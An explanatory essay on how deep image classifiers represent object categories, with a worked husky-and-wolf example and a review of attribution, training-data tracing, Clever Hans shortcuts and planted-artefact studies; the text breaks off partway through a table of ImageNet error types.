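# How deep networks represent object categories, and how to explain that representation

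## What it means for a network to represent a category

An image classifier is a program that names the kind of object in a photograph, such as a dog, wolf or table. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks. Engineers train such a network by showing it a very large number of labelled photographs while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody has to write in a description of a dog. The trained network can work extremely well, yet nobody can point to the place inside it where "dog" is stored. Research on how networks represent object categories tries to find out what they contain instead. This research belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks. It also borrows much from neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, where people have argued for decades about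 what it takes for a brain to represent something.

### From pixels to a label

The usual setting is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, or classes. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe the contest that made it famous. Entrants trained a program on 1.2 million images and then had it label 50,000 new ones. In 2012, a network named AlexNet failed to include the right class among its five best guesses for 16.4% of the test images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, which was not a deep network. Later networks reduced this error rate to below 1%. The contest has ended, but researchers still use the images.

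A network receives an image as a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels high and 224 wide, a common size, has 50,176 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, so the list is 150,528 numbers long. These numbers go into a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image. Each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. Training changes the weights but leaves the connections between units as the engineers designed them.

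The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector. This vector is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. Two photographs that produce similar activations are close together in this space, even if their pixels are very different.

In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image. The network applies the same weights at every position, and the units that share those weights form a channel. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information between the patches layer by layer. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a vision transformer called DINOv2, in a version that represents each image as 261 vectors of 768 numbers. DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images and has no "dog" output, but people use its activations to distinguish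 dogs from everything else. A network can therefore hold useful information about a category without being trained on the category's name.

A classifier's last layer has one unit for each named class. Each unit outputs a logit, a score for its class that can be any real number. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

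### A husky in the snow

For example, a classifier small enough to work through by hand might have three classes and a last layer that receives three activations, which track fur, a muzzle and snow. When the classifier is shown a husky standing in snow, the activations are 2 for fur, 1.5 for muzzle and 1 for snow.

| Class | Weight on fur | Weight on muzzle | Weight on snow | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
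| dog | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2×2 + 2×1.5 + 0×1 = 7 |
| wolf | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 2×2 + 1.8×1.5 + 1×1 = 7.7 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network misclassifies the husky, which is a dog, as a wolf. Softmax gives wolf about 67%, dog 33% and table a few hundredths of one percent. The snow activation causes the error. If it is set to 0, the score for wolf drops to 6.7, below dog's 7. Snow is a shortcut here, a cue that often appeared with the label "wolf" in the training photographs but is not part of a wolf.

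All three activations are accurate, since the picture does contain fur, a muzzle and snow. The mistake is in how the last layer uses them. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) calls this "misuse", which occurs when an internal state carries accurate information in a convenient form but the rest of the system puts it to the wrong use.

### Reading out and intervening

On the loosest usage, this little network trivially represents both snow and dogs, because any internal activation counts as a representation. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine learning researchers often use the word this way. Baker and colleagues place that usage at the lowest of three levels, where a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the middle level, the information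 must be relevant to some goal or in a usable format, and at the top level the system must use it. When they asked visitors to a conference poster in 2024 where they stood, some placed their thinking at a higher level than their published work, and nobody did the reverse. This informal poll suggests that people tend to mean more by the word than their experiments can support.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a stricter definition. A pattern of activity represents a property if an observer can reliably read the property out of the pattern, and if intervening on the pattern changes the system's behaviour as expected. The snow activation meets both conditions. Its value tracks snow, and turning it down reduces support for "wolf", as it should if the activation represents snow and snow counts towards "wolf".

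Reading out is too weak a criterion for representation on its own. If we gave the toy network a fourth unit that tracked whether the photograph was taken at night, with a weight of 0 for every class, anyone with access to the network could read night or day off that unit perfectly, but setting the unit to a million would not change any logit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from work on human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people went on to categorise the object.

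What can be read out of a network also depends on the decoder. The signals leaving the eye contain all the information the brain uses to tell a dog from a table by sight, so a powerful enough decoder could do the same from the retina alone. But the decoder would then be doing the recognising. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the extreme example of systems that attach a language model to a frozen image network and train the language model to write captions. The language model could be called an elaborate read-out device, but its captions would not show that the image network could write English. Researchers therefore usually restrict themselves to a simple decoder, often a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is about what a single unit in the next layer could compute.

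Intervention is not enough on its own either, because forcing a unit to a new value can change the network's behaviour even if the unit carries no information. Suppose the toy network has another unit that puts out 0 for every image it ever receives and feeds into "table" with a weight of 1. Forcing it to 10 makes the table logit 10, which beats wolf's 7.7, so the network classifies the husky as a table. But because the unit never varies on its own, it carries no information about tables or anything else. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a stroke may well stop a frog catching prey without being a representation of prey. Even a well-aimed intervention can leave it unclear what the activity represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and drives its snapping at prey, but they still disagree about whether the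 activity there means something like "food" or "small moving object".

The definition can miss information that a computation depends on. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is also encrypted, so a simple decoder would find nothing, although the computation depends on the hidden content throughout. Such schemes are too slow for many practical purposes, and there is no evidence that image classifiers work this way. Still, failing to decode a property is weaker evidence that a network doesn't represent it than succeeding is evidence that it does.

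Harding also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property, since we talk about representations partly to explain errors. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes this, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. The husky example gives the objection some support, because the network represents fur, muzzle and snow correctly and still gives the wrong label.

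### Four forms a category could take

Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle, the physical or numerical thing that carries the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends this distinction to people who study networks. The content "dog" has at least four candidate vehicles, and they lead to different predictions about how the network will respond to a new photograph.

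The simplest way for a network to represent a category is with a dedicated unit. Neuroscientists once speculated about "gnostic cells", neurons that fire for one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. If a network had a unit like that for dogs, it would classify a new photograph as a dog exactly when the unit became active, and silencing the unit would stop the network from recognizing dogs without affecting how it recognizes wolves or tables. In one sense every classifier has such a unit, because engineers put one per class in the last layer. Whether earlier layers also have them is an open question. Fel and colleagues list the standard concerns that single units often respond to several unrelated things, and that a network with one unit per feature could never represent more features than it has units.

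Representing a category as a direction avoids that limit. "Dog" is then a particular mix of all the units in a layer, and the network measures how much of the mix an image contains by multiplying each activation by its weight in the mix and adding the results. The dog weights in the toy example, (2, 2, 0), are such a direction. A space with many axes can hold an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so a layer of 768 units could store far more than 768 features, with some interference between them. Researchers call this superposition. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that directions are the best description of every concept in a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. If "dog" is a direction, a new image scores higher the further its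 activations extend that way, however far they go.

A network might instead compare a new image with a prototype, roughly a typical dog, or with many particular dogs from training whose traces survive in the weights. These two methods can give different answers for unusual animals. A hairless dog is very different from the typical dog, so a prototype rule would probably miss it, while a network that retained a few hairless examples would classify it correctly. Such comparisons are plausible in real systems, since DINOv2's training includes scoring images against 128,000 learned prototypes.

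The last candidate is a bounded region of activation space. The idea comes from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that natural human concepts occupy convex regions, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the region. On this account, any point between two dogs' activations also represents a dog, and a point outside the region does not, however far it lies in a direction associated with dogs. Fel and colleagues propose a version for vision transformers in which an image's activation is a sum of points from several such regions. For an image of a brown rabbit, one point might represent rabbit among animals, another brown among colours and a third fluffy among textures.

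These ways of representing a category often give the same label. For an activation vector *h* and a prototype *p*, the squared distance is ‖*h*‖² − 2*h·p* + ‖*p*‖². The term ‖*h*‖² is the same for every prototype, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest *h·p* − ‖*p*‖²/2. This score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so a direction with a suitable constant for each category would always pick the same label. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) also shows that a standard last layer with softmax always divides its input space into convex regions, one per class, as do nearest-prototype rules.

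The accounts can disagree when activations are far from their usual values. If we treat the rows of weights in the table as prototypes, the husky's vector, (2, 1.5, 1), is 0.3 from wolf, 1.1 from dog and 2.7 from table, so the nearest prototype is wolf, which also has the highest logit. Multiplying the husky's activations by ten raises the logits to 77 for wolf and 70 for dog, and softmax then gives wolf a probability of 99.9%. But the new point is 24.1 from the wolf prototype and 24.4 from the dog prototype, so it is almost equally far from both and close to neither. If wolves fill a bounded region of ordinary size, the point is outside it and doesn't count as a wolf. (The wolf region in this toy example is convex but has no outer edge, so a convex region isn't necessarily bounded.) If there were a dedicated wolf unit, its activation alone would determine whether the point counted as a wolf.

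Hu and colleagues recommend treating any such choice of vehicle as a hypothesis to test, since a method that looks for units will tend to find units. Their example is the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode information about a task from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. For image networks, the evidence on directions and regions comes mostly from attempts to break activations down into features, and it does not establish that representations take a single form.

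### Three questions about one network

People mean different things by an "explanation" of a classifier. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish explanations of individual predictions, of a model's overall behaviour, and of what it has learned to represent. A heatmap showing which pixels contributed most to one answer explains a prediction. The discovery that a prize-winning classifier often recognised horses by a photographer's copyright tag concerns its behaviour over many images. Generating a picture of what a network has learned about the class "car" is an attempt to explain its representation. Davies and Khakzar compare the shift from explaining outputs to studying internals with psychology's move in the 1960s from behaviourism, which studied only stimulus and response, to theories about what happens in the mind between them.

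In the toy network, all three questions have short answers. The network labeled this photograph "wolf" because snow added 1 to the wolf score and nothing to the dog score, which was enough to make the wolf score higher. Over many photographs, subtracting one row of weights from the other shows that dog beats wolf whenever the snow activation is less than a fifth of the muzzle activation. The network therefore labels most dogs in deep snow as wolves and, less obviously, any wolf on bare grass as a dog. For dogs, it has learned to give fur and muzzle equal weight and snow no weight.

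That last answer was easy to give because the example came with its activations already named. A real network has thousands of unlabelled units. Researchers would have to find out whether the "fur" unit responds only to fur or also to carpets, and how the earlier layers computed its activation. Even the explanation of the single photograph relies on this work. Harding describes a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that this happened because the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. Checking that suggestion requires an account of what it means for the model to represent a word as a verb. Similarly, the explanation "it was the snow" assumes that one of the numbers inside the network stands for snow.

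So an explanation of one label already draws on an account of what the network represents. It is harder to say whether explaining labels adds anything to that account. Suppose somebody correctly explained, one at a time, every label a network gave to the 50,000 ImageNet test images, including the mistakes. Would that person then know what the network has learned about dogs?

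## What the explanation of one misclassification shows

Someone trying to explain every label would probably start with the mistakes, such as a husky labelled "wolf", because they call for explanation more than correct labels do. Researchers explain a single error by marking the parts of the image that produced it, finding the training images that led to it, or working out the smallest change that would correct it. Such an explanation can be accurate and still leave out most of what the network has learned about both categories.

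### Marking parts of the image

Attribution methods score the parts of one input by their contribution to one output. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the logit falls. Gradient methods calculate how fast the logit would change if each pixel changed slightly, and often multiply that rate by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the rates along a straight path from a blank reference image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the logit among the units of the previous layer, then divides each unit's share among the units before it, and so on back to the pixels. The pixel scores add up to the logit. Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap.

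Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that needs no access to the inside of the network. LIME cuts the photograph into patches of similar colour, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model, *g*, which predicts the classifier's probability for one class from the list of patches left visible. The fit minimises

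Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability for copy *z*, *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible, and π(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy departs from the original. The patches with the largest weights in *g* are the explanation. Since *g* only has to match the classifier near one photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that it may not match elsewhere. Features that matter across many images may not matter in this one, and the reverse.

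The husky in the snow comes from the best-known demonstration of LIME. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a single weighted sum turned into a probability, and its inputs were activations from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were right, and the two errors were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned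 snow.

So the experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a flaw the experimenters had planted. Later accounts tend to present that flaw as a discovery. Samek and Müller, for example, cite the experiment as showing that current deep networks tell wolves from huskies mainly by snow, although the part that learned the distinction was a logistic regression trained on 20 deliberately biased examples. The students also answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group, so repetition may explain some of the change in their answers.

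*LIMEtree* (2020) concludes that the importance of snow in the famous photograph is in doubt, because LIME's explanation depends on the colour it uses to hide parts of the image. If LIME fills a patch of snow with its average colour, the off-white patch still looks like snow, and the classifier may hardly react. For the rigged classifier, the paper's conclusion seems too strong. The 60 extra photographs showed that classifier's dependence on snow without LIME, but most errors come without such a check.

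A simpler case shows that even a sensible-looking heatmap needs a lot of interpretation. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, examined a handwritten 3 that a network with over 99% accuracy had misclassified as a 2. Several explanation methods marked the top and left strokes as evidence for a 2, and the left stroke as evidence against a 3. Perhaps the network gives too little weight to whether lines are continuous, or perhaps the training set had too few 3s with a stroke like that. The heatmaps fit both explanations, although the first is about what the network represents and the second is about its training data. Alber calls both explanations presumptions, which hold only if the heatmaps are meaningful.

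The methods often disagree on photographs. For one image that a network mislabelled "pinwheel", some heatmaps highlighted the right side of a hood, and Alber could only speculate about why. A method's settings also affect its heatmap. Switching the reference image for integrated gradients from black to white changed the heatmap considerably, although neither reference contains any information about the photograph.

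### Tracing an error to the training set

A second kind of explanation looks for the training images responsible. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a logit can be written as a sum with one term per training image:

logit for class *j* = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ (*f*ᵢ · *f*ₜ)

*f*ₜ is the vector of the test image's activations just before the last layer, and *f*ᵢ is the same vector for training image *i*. Their dot product is large when the network represents the two images similarly. The number αᵢⱼ is positive if raising the score for class *j* would reduce the training error on image *i*, and negative if lowering the score would reduce it. A training image with a positive α therefore raises the class's score for images the network represents similarly, and one with a negative α lowers it. The result holds if training penalised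 large weights in the last layer and continued until small changes to those weights no longer reduced the combined error and penalty.

Yeh and colleagues applied this method to a network trained on photographs of animals. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. All four showed antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues infer that these labels trained the network to lower the antelope score when small antelopes appear beside something bigger. The network also misclassified 8 of the training antelopes, 6 of them as deer.

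This explanation leads from 12 photographs to a fault in the data that affects the whole category, which is about as much as anyone could hope to learn from so few errors. But the agreement among the 12 is less striking than it sounds, because the α of a training image is the same for every test image. Only the similarity term can vary, and antelopes resemble one another. The four images might well rank just as high for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly, in which case they would not explain why these 12 went wrong. They also explain only half of the error. A picture labelled "zebra" can lower the antelope score, but something else has to raise "deer" above all the other animals. Removing the four images and retraining the network would test their effect directly. Yeh and colleagues recommend cleaning up such images, but their evidence that the images caused the errors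 is the decomposition itself.

Influence functions, an older method, estimate how the error on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more. Yeh and colleagues found them slow and sometimes uninformative. For more than 30% of the test images they examined from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the estimated influence of every training image was exactly zero.

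### The smallest correction

The remaining approach is to find what would have to be different for the label to be right. For the toy classifier's husky, lowering the snow activation from 1 to just under 0.3, a fifth of the muzzle activation, corrects the label. Raising the muzzle activation instead would also work, but only if it went from 1.5 to above 5. The smallest correction by straight-line distance, 0.69, raises muzzle to about 1.63, lowers snow to about 0.33, and leaves fur unchanged.

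This kind of explanation is easy to use because it identifies something that could have been different. It is harder to apply to pixels, where the smallest change that corrects a label is often too faint for a person to see. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only changes that people would recognise, such as removing the snow, but then the explanation depends partly on which changes the researchers chose to allow.

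The correction also depends on which label counts as right. Samek and Müller point out that explanations are relative, so "why is this a car?" and "why is this a car and not a truck?" can have different answers. Someone asking about a misclassification nearly always means the second kind of question.

### One contrast at one input

In *Explaining the Unexplained*, Kumar, Wong and Taylor (2017) took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained its last two layers on ten dog breeds, reaching an accuracy of 58.74%. The network labelled one Chihuahua a Shih-Tzu, but the heatmap for "Chihuahua" was centred on the same distinctive features as in correctly labelled Chihuahuas. Someone who saw only that heatmap would have expected the correct label.

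The other heatmaps explained the error. When the researchers coloured each part of the image by the class that responded to it most strongly, the strong responses were for "Shih-Tzu". The "Chihuahua" class had responded in the right places, but the "Shih-Tzu" class had responded more strongly there. The same pattern appeared when the network misclassified a Ridgeback as an Afghan Hound.

The toy classifier does the same with its husky. Multiplying each activation by its weight splits the logits up exactly:

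| | Fur | Muzzle | Snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf logit | 4 | 2.7 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Dog logit | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Wolf minus dog | 0 | −0.3 | +1 | 0.7 |
| Wolf minus table | 4 | 2.7 | 1 | 7.7 |

In the dog row, the whole logit comes from fur and muzzle, as it should, but the label is still wrong because the wolf logit is 0.7 higher. Snow adds 1 to this gap, muzzle subtracts 0.3, and fur adds nothing because it supports both animals equally. "It called the dog a wolf because of the snow" is therefore a correct and complete explanation of the mistake. But it doesn't mention fur, which contributes more than any other feature to the wolf logit. Fur and muzzle together supply 6.7 of that logit's 7.7.

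Snow supplies 1/7.7, or 13%, of the husky's wolf logit, but this share doesn't measure how much the error reveals about what makes something a wolf to this network, because it depends on how we write the weights. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same weights to every class changes no probability. If we subtract 2 from every class's weight on fur and 1.8 from every class's weight on muzzle, the wolf's weights become (0, 0, 1), the dog's (0, 0.2, 0) and the table's (−2, −1.8, 0). The husky's logits become 1 for wolf, 0.3 for dog and −6.7 for table. The network gives the same probabilities as before for every image, but snow now supplies the whole wolf logit.

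The objection is sound, and it rules out any argument based on shares of a single logit. But the differences between classes are the same in both versions. On this photograph, wolf's logit exceeds table's by 7.7, with 4 of that from fur, 2.7 from muzzle and 1 from snow. These contrasts are what the network has learned about wolves, in the sense that they determine every label and probability it gives. In this classifier "wolf" has two contrasts, one with dog and one with table. In an ImageNet classifier each category has 999, and the usual explanation of an error shows only one of them.

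It also shows this contrast for only one input. If we give the toy classifier a photograph of a table in the snow, with no fur and no muzzle, the activations are 0, 0 and 1. The logits are 1 for wolf and 0 for both dog and table, so the network classifies the table as a wolf, with a probability of about 58%. Fur has its largest weight in the contrast between wolf and table, but it contributes nothing here because the picture contains none. The explanation is again "snow". Someone could therefore explain both mistakes fully without learning that the network associates wolves with fur.

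The problem is worse in a deep network. The last layer's weights are the same for every image, but the earlier layers are not linear, so the effect of a patch of pixels on the logits can change with the rest of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues' example of an acoustic guitar that Inception labelled "electric guitar" shows how easy it is to overlook the comparison between classes. They attribute the mistake to the fretboard, which LIME had highlighted for "electric guitar", but acoustic guitars have fretboards too. The fretboard may explain why the network chose some kind of guitar, but explaining why it chose electric over acoustic requires comparing the fretboard's effect on the two scores.

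### Which labels get an explanation

Errors are also an unrepresentative sample of a network's behavior. A good classifier makes few of them, and they tend to occur where two categories are close together. Yeh and colleagues' network classified 92% of antelopes correctly and mistook most of the rest for deer. Someone who studied only those errors could learn something about how the network separates antelopes from deer, but little about how it separates antelopes from whales. Every dog that the toy network misclassifies has some snow in the photograph, so someone who saw only the errors might wrongly conclude that snow always matters when the network classifies a dog, though it has no effect on whether the network scores "dog" above "table".

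This argument can be taken too far. The boundary between two categories determines which side every image falls on, so the images near it are a sensible place to look for what separates the categories. Also, not all errors are borderline cases, and errors can be common. The breed classifier got 41% of its dogs wrong. The problem is that errors reveal only the parts of the boundary that the test images happen to cross.

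Explaining a misclassification also misses correct answers that rest on the wrong cue, which is a more serious gap. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that became famous around 1900 because it seemed able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. According to Samek and Müller, he was right about 90% of the time, so a list of his mistakes would have been short and revealed little.

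*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its data set, PASCAL VOC 2007, had such a tag near the bottom. The classifier no longer found a horse when the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, but it did find one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. It used Fisher vectors rather than a deep network. This earlier technique summarises small patterns of edges and passes the summary to a linear classifier. A deep network trained for the same task responded to the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to it. The scores of the two classifiers did not reveal that one relied on the tag, because they were almost equal on horses, at 80.5%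 and 81.6% average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't.

The deep network also took a shortcut, using the padding around photographs to recognise aeroplanes. Its input had to be square, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border, which usually gave aeroplane photographs plain blue margins. They missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it after a program had sorted the heatmaps into clusters. They confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

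In all these cases the network's answers were correct, so a person who explained only errors would have had nothing to explain. Errors on a benchmark can't reveal a shortcut that works throughout that benchmark, but the same shortcut can still cause errors on other images. The Fisher vector classifier relied on water to recognise boats, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. The copyright tag would also have caused errors if the benchmark had included tagged cars, but it didn't, so the researchers had to create such an image.

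For every class in ImageNet, Alber compared how much of each heatmap fell inside and outside the box that marked the object. "Basketball" had the lowest share inside. The network classified basketball pictures correctly, but apparently did so by responding to the game and ignoring the ball. It mislabelled a basketball photographed on its own as a ping-pong ball. That error looks random by itself, but makes much more sense alongside the heatmaps of the pictures the network got right.

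### The same behaviour from different insides

Someone who could explain every label, right and wrong, on every possible image would know all the contrasts and could predict anything the network would do. They might still not know how the network represents its categories, because two networks can behave identically but work differently inside.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, built a pair of networks like this. Each network draws a single picture of a skull by taking the position of a pixel, given by two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputting that pixel's colour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked as parents. The researchers rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computed.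 They then gave a second network with the same layout random weights and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

Since the only input is a position, one can also draw the activation of every hidden unit as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the layers, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units were a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the final output. Varying some individual weights in the evolved network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, whereas varying weights in the trained network produced only meaningless distortions. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several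 unconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.

This example is close to ideal for showing the limits of explaining behaviour. Neither network makes any errors, and the picture shows each one's output at every pixel in its grid. More generally, if two networks compute exactly the same function, occlusion, LIME and gradient methods must give identical explanations for both, because those methods depend only on how the output varies with the input. The difference between the skull networks appeared when the researchers looked at the hidden units and altered the weights.

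The skull example is much less informative about image classifiers. A network that maps three numbers to a colour has no categories, photographs or unseen test images to deal with, and Kumar, Clune and colleagues describe it as a toy domain and an analogy for larger models. They report the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, and for networks built from more standard units. But an image classifier has to handle millions of photographs, which might force it to reuse what it learns in a way that copying one picture does not. Two separately trained classifiers will also usually disagree on some images, so their errors could help to tell them apart. The skull example shows that a network's behaviour need not reveal its representation, but it does not show that ordinary classifiers have fractured representations.

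### Planted artefacts

All of this assumes that the explanation of an individual label is correct and that someone can read it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption by planting shortcuts in networks and checking whether explanations exposed them. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds. In each data set, they added an artefact to the training images of only one class. The artefacts were a hospital tag, added to every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background.

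To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that lacked the artefact and that the network did not assign to the chosen class. They added the artefact and counted how many images the network now assigned to that class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% moved into the class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every artefact and every class. They therefore knew which networks had learned the shortcut before they looked at any explanation.

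They tested four attribution methods, including integrated gradients. They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user must name in advance, and a ranking of training images by influence functions. They compared the attribution heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four attribution methods when the artefact was a tag.

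| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged images: similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network, tagged images: similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Untagged images: similarity between the two networks' heatmaps | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that someone who suspects the tag and examines a tagged image will usually see the heatmap fall on it. But the second row shows that the heatmaps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network used it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient method's heatmaps were even closer to the tag for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even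 when the researchers knew it was there.

The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert such a user. The numbers are less clear. Many count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. But a user with a single network has no second heatmap to compare, and wouldn't know what a difference meant. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, with fewer false alarms. It missed the blur, and testing other concepts gave no hint of any of the artefacts. Influence rankings brought up more contaminated training images for spurious networks, but only when the researchers already knew which test images to examine.

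The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. With no explanations, the median rating for a spurious classifier was 4. Participants who didn't know about the artefacts gave it a 3, the midpoint of the scale, with any of the three kinds of explanation. Among participants who knew about the artefacts, only those who saw TCAV's results rated it as low as 2.

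Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, first criticising the similarity measure. In an artificial test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for agreement with the correct answer, compared with 1 for perfect heatmaps. They then replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which they trained to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it was spurious. For each artefact they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. Guessing would be right half the time. Given heatmaps, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% on the other. It also beat chance when given influential training images or concept-based explanations. It often succeeded even on images that had no artefact and belonged to an unaffected class.

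So the explanations did contain information about the shortcut, often in a form that people could not see. This corrects the claim that the methods fail, but it offers little help to someone with one unfamiliar network, because the second classifier had learned from 140 networks already sorted into spurious and normal, with the same artefact it would later have to detect. Cardozo and colleagues also worked with simple shapes, and it is unclear how well the approach would work on photographs.

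A misclassification can make a shortcut easier to spot. The attribution methods did best on images that contained the artefact, when the researchers asked about the class it went with. An image misclassified because of a shortcut contains the artefact, and the network's wrong answer shows which class to ask about. When a husky in snow is labelled "wolf", the viewer sees the snow and the wrong label together and only has to suspect the snow. Because the methods also give false alarms, that suspicion still needs a separate test, such as replacing the snow with grass and running the network again.

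### What one error can refute

A single error is most useful as a counterexample. Correctly labelled boats at sea can't prove that a classifier recognises boats by their shape, however many there are, because the water is always there too. But one shipwreck on land labelled "aeroplane" shows that the shape is not sufficient. The lone basketball shows that the network needs more than a ball to give the label "basketball", and the Chihuahua shows that a network can respond to the right features and still give the wrong label. None of these errors shows what the network does represent.

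The husky refutes the claim that the toy classifier tells dogs from wolves by the animal alone, but not the claim that it recognises dogs by fur and muzzle. Snow affects the contrast between wolf and dog and between wolf and table, but not between dog and table, so the shortcut belongs to "wolf". The husky photograph can't establish this by itself, because it shows only the gap between the wolf and dog scores. Adding 1 to the wolf score for snow would produce the same gap as subtracting 1 from the dog score.

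## What patterns across many mistakes show

A second mistake can show whether the toy classifier mislabeled the husky because snow raises the wolf score or only because snow lowers the dog score. If snow raises the wolf score, the classifier will also label a table in the snow "wolf". Lowering the dog score wouldn't cause that mistake. Comparing many errors can therefore reveal things that one error can't, as long as the errors are real. Researchers usually count an answer as wrong when it differs from the label in the data set, and in ImageNet the label is often wrong.

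### Which mistakes are real

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked by hand every apparent mistake one large vision transformer made on about 20,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the ones researchers normally test on. Earlier reviewers had listed all the acceptable labels they knew of for each of the 20,000 images, and the network gave 676 answers that were not on the lists. A panel of five reviewers set aside 298 of these because the answer was correct or unclear, or because the original label was faulty. One was "taxi", for a car with no obvious sign of being one except its yellow colour. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and accepted the answer.

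That left 378 mistakes, which the panel sorted into four kinds.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
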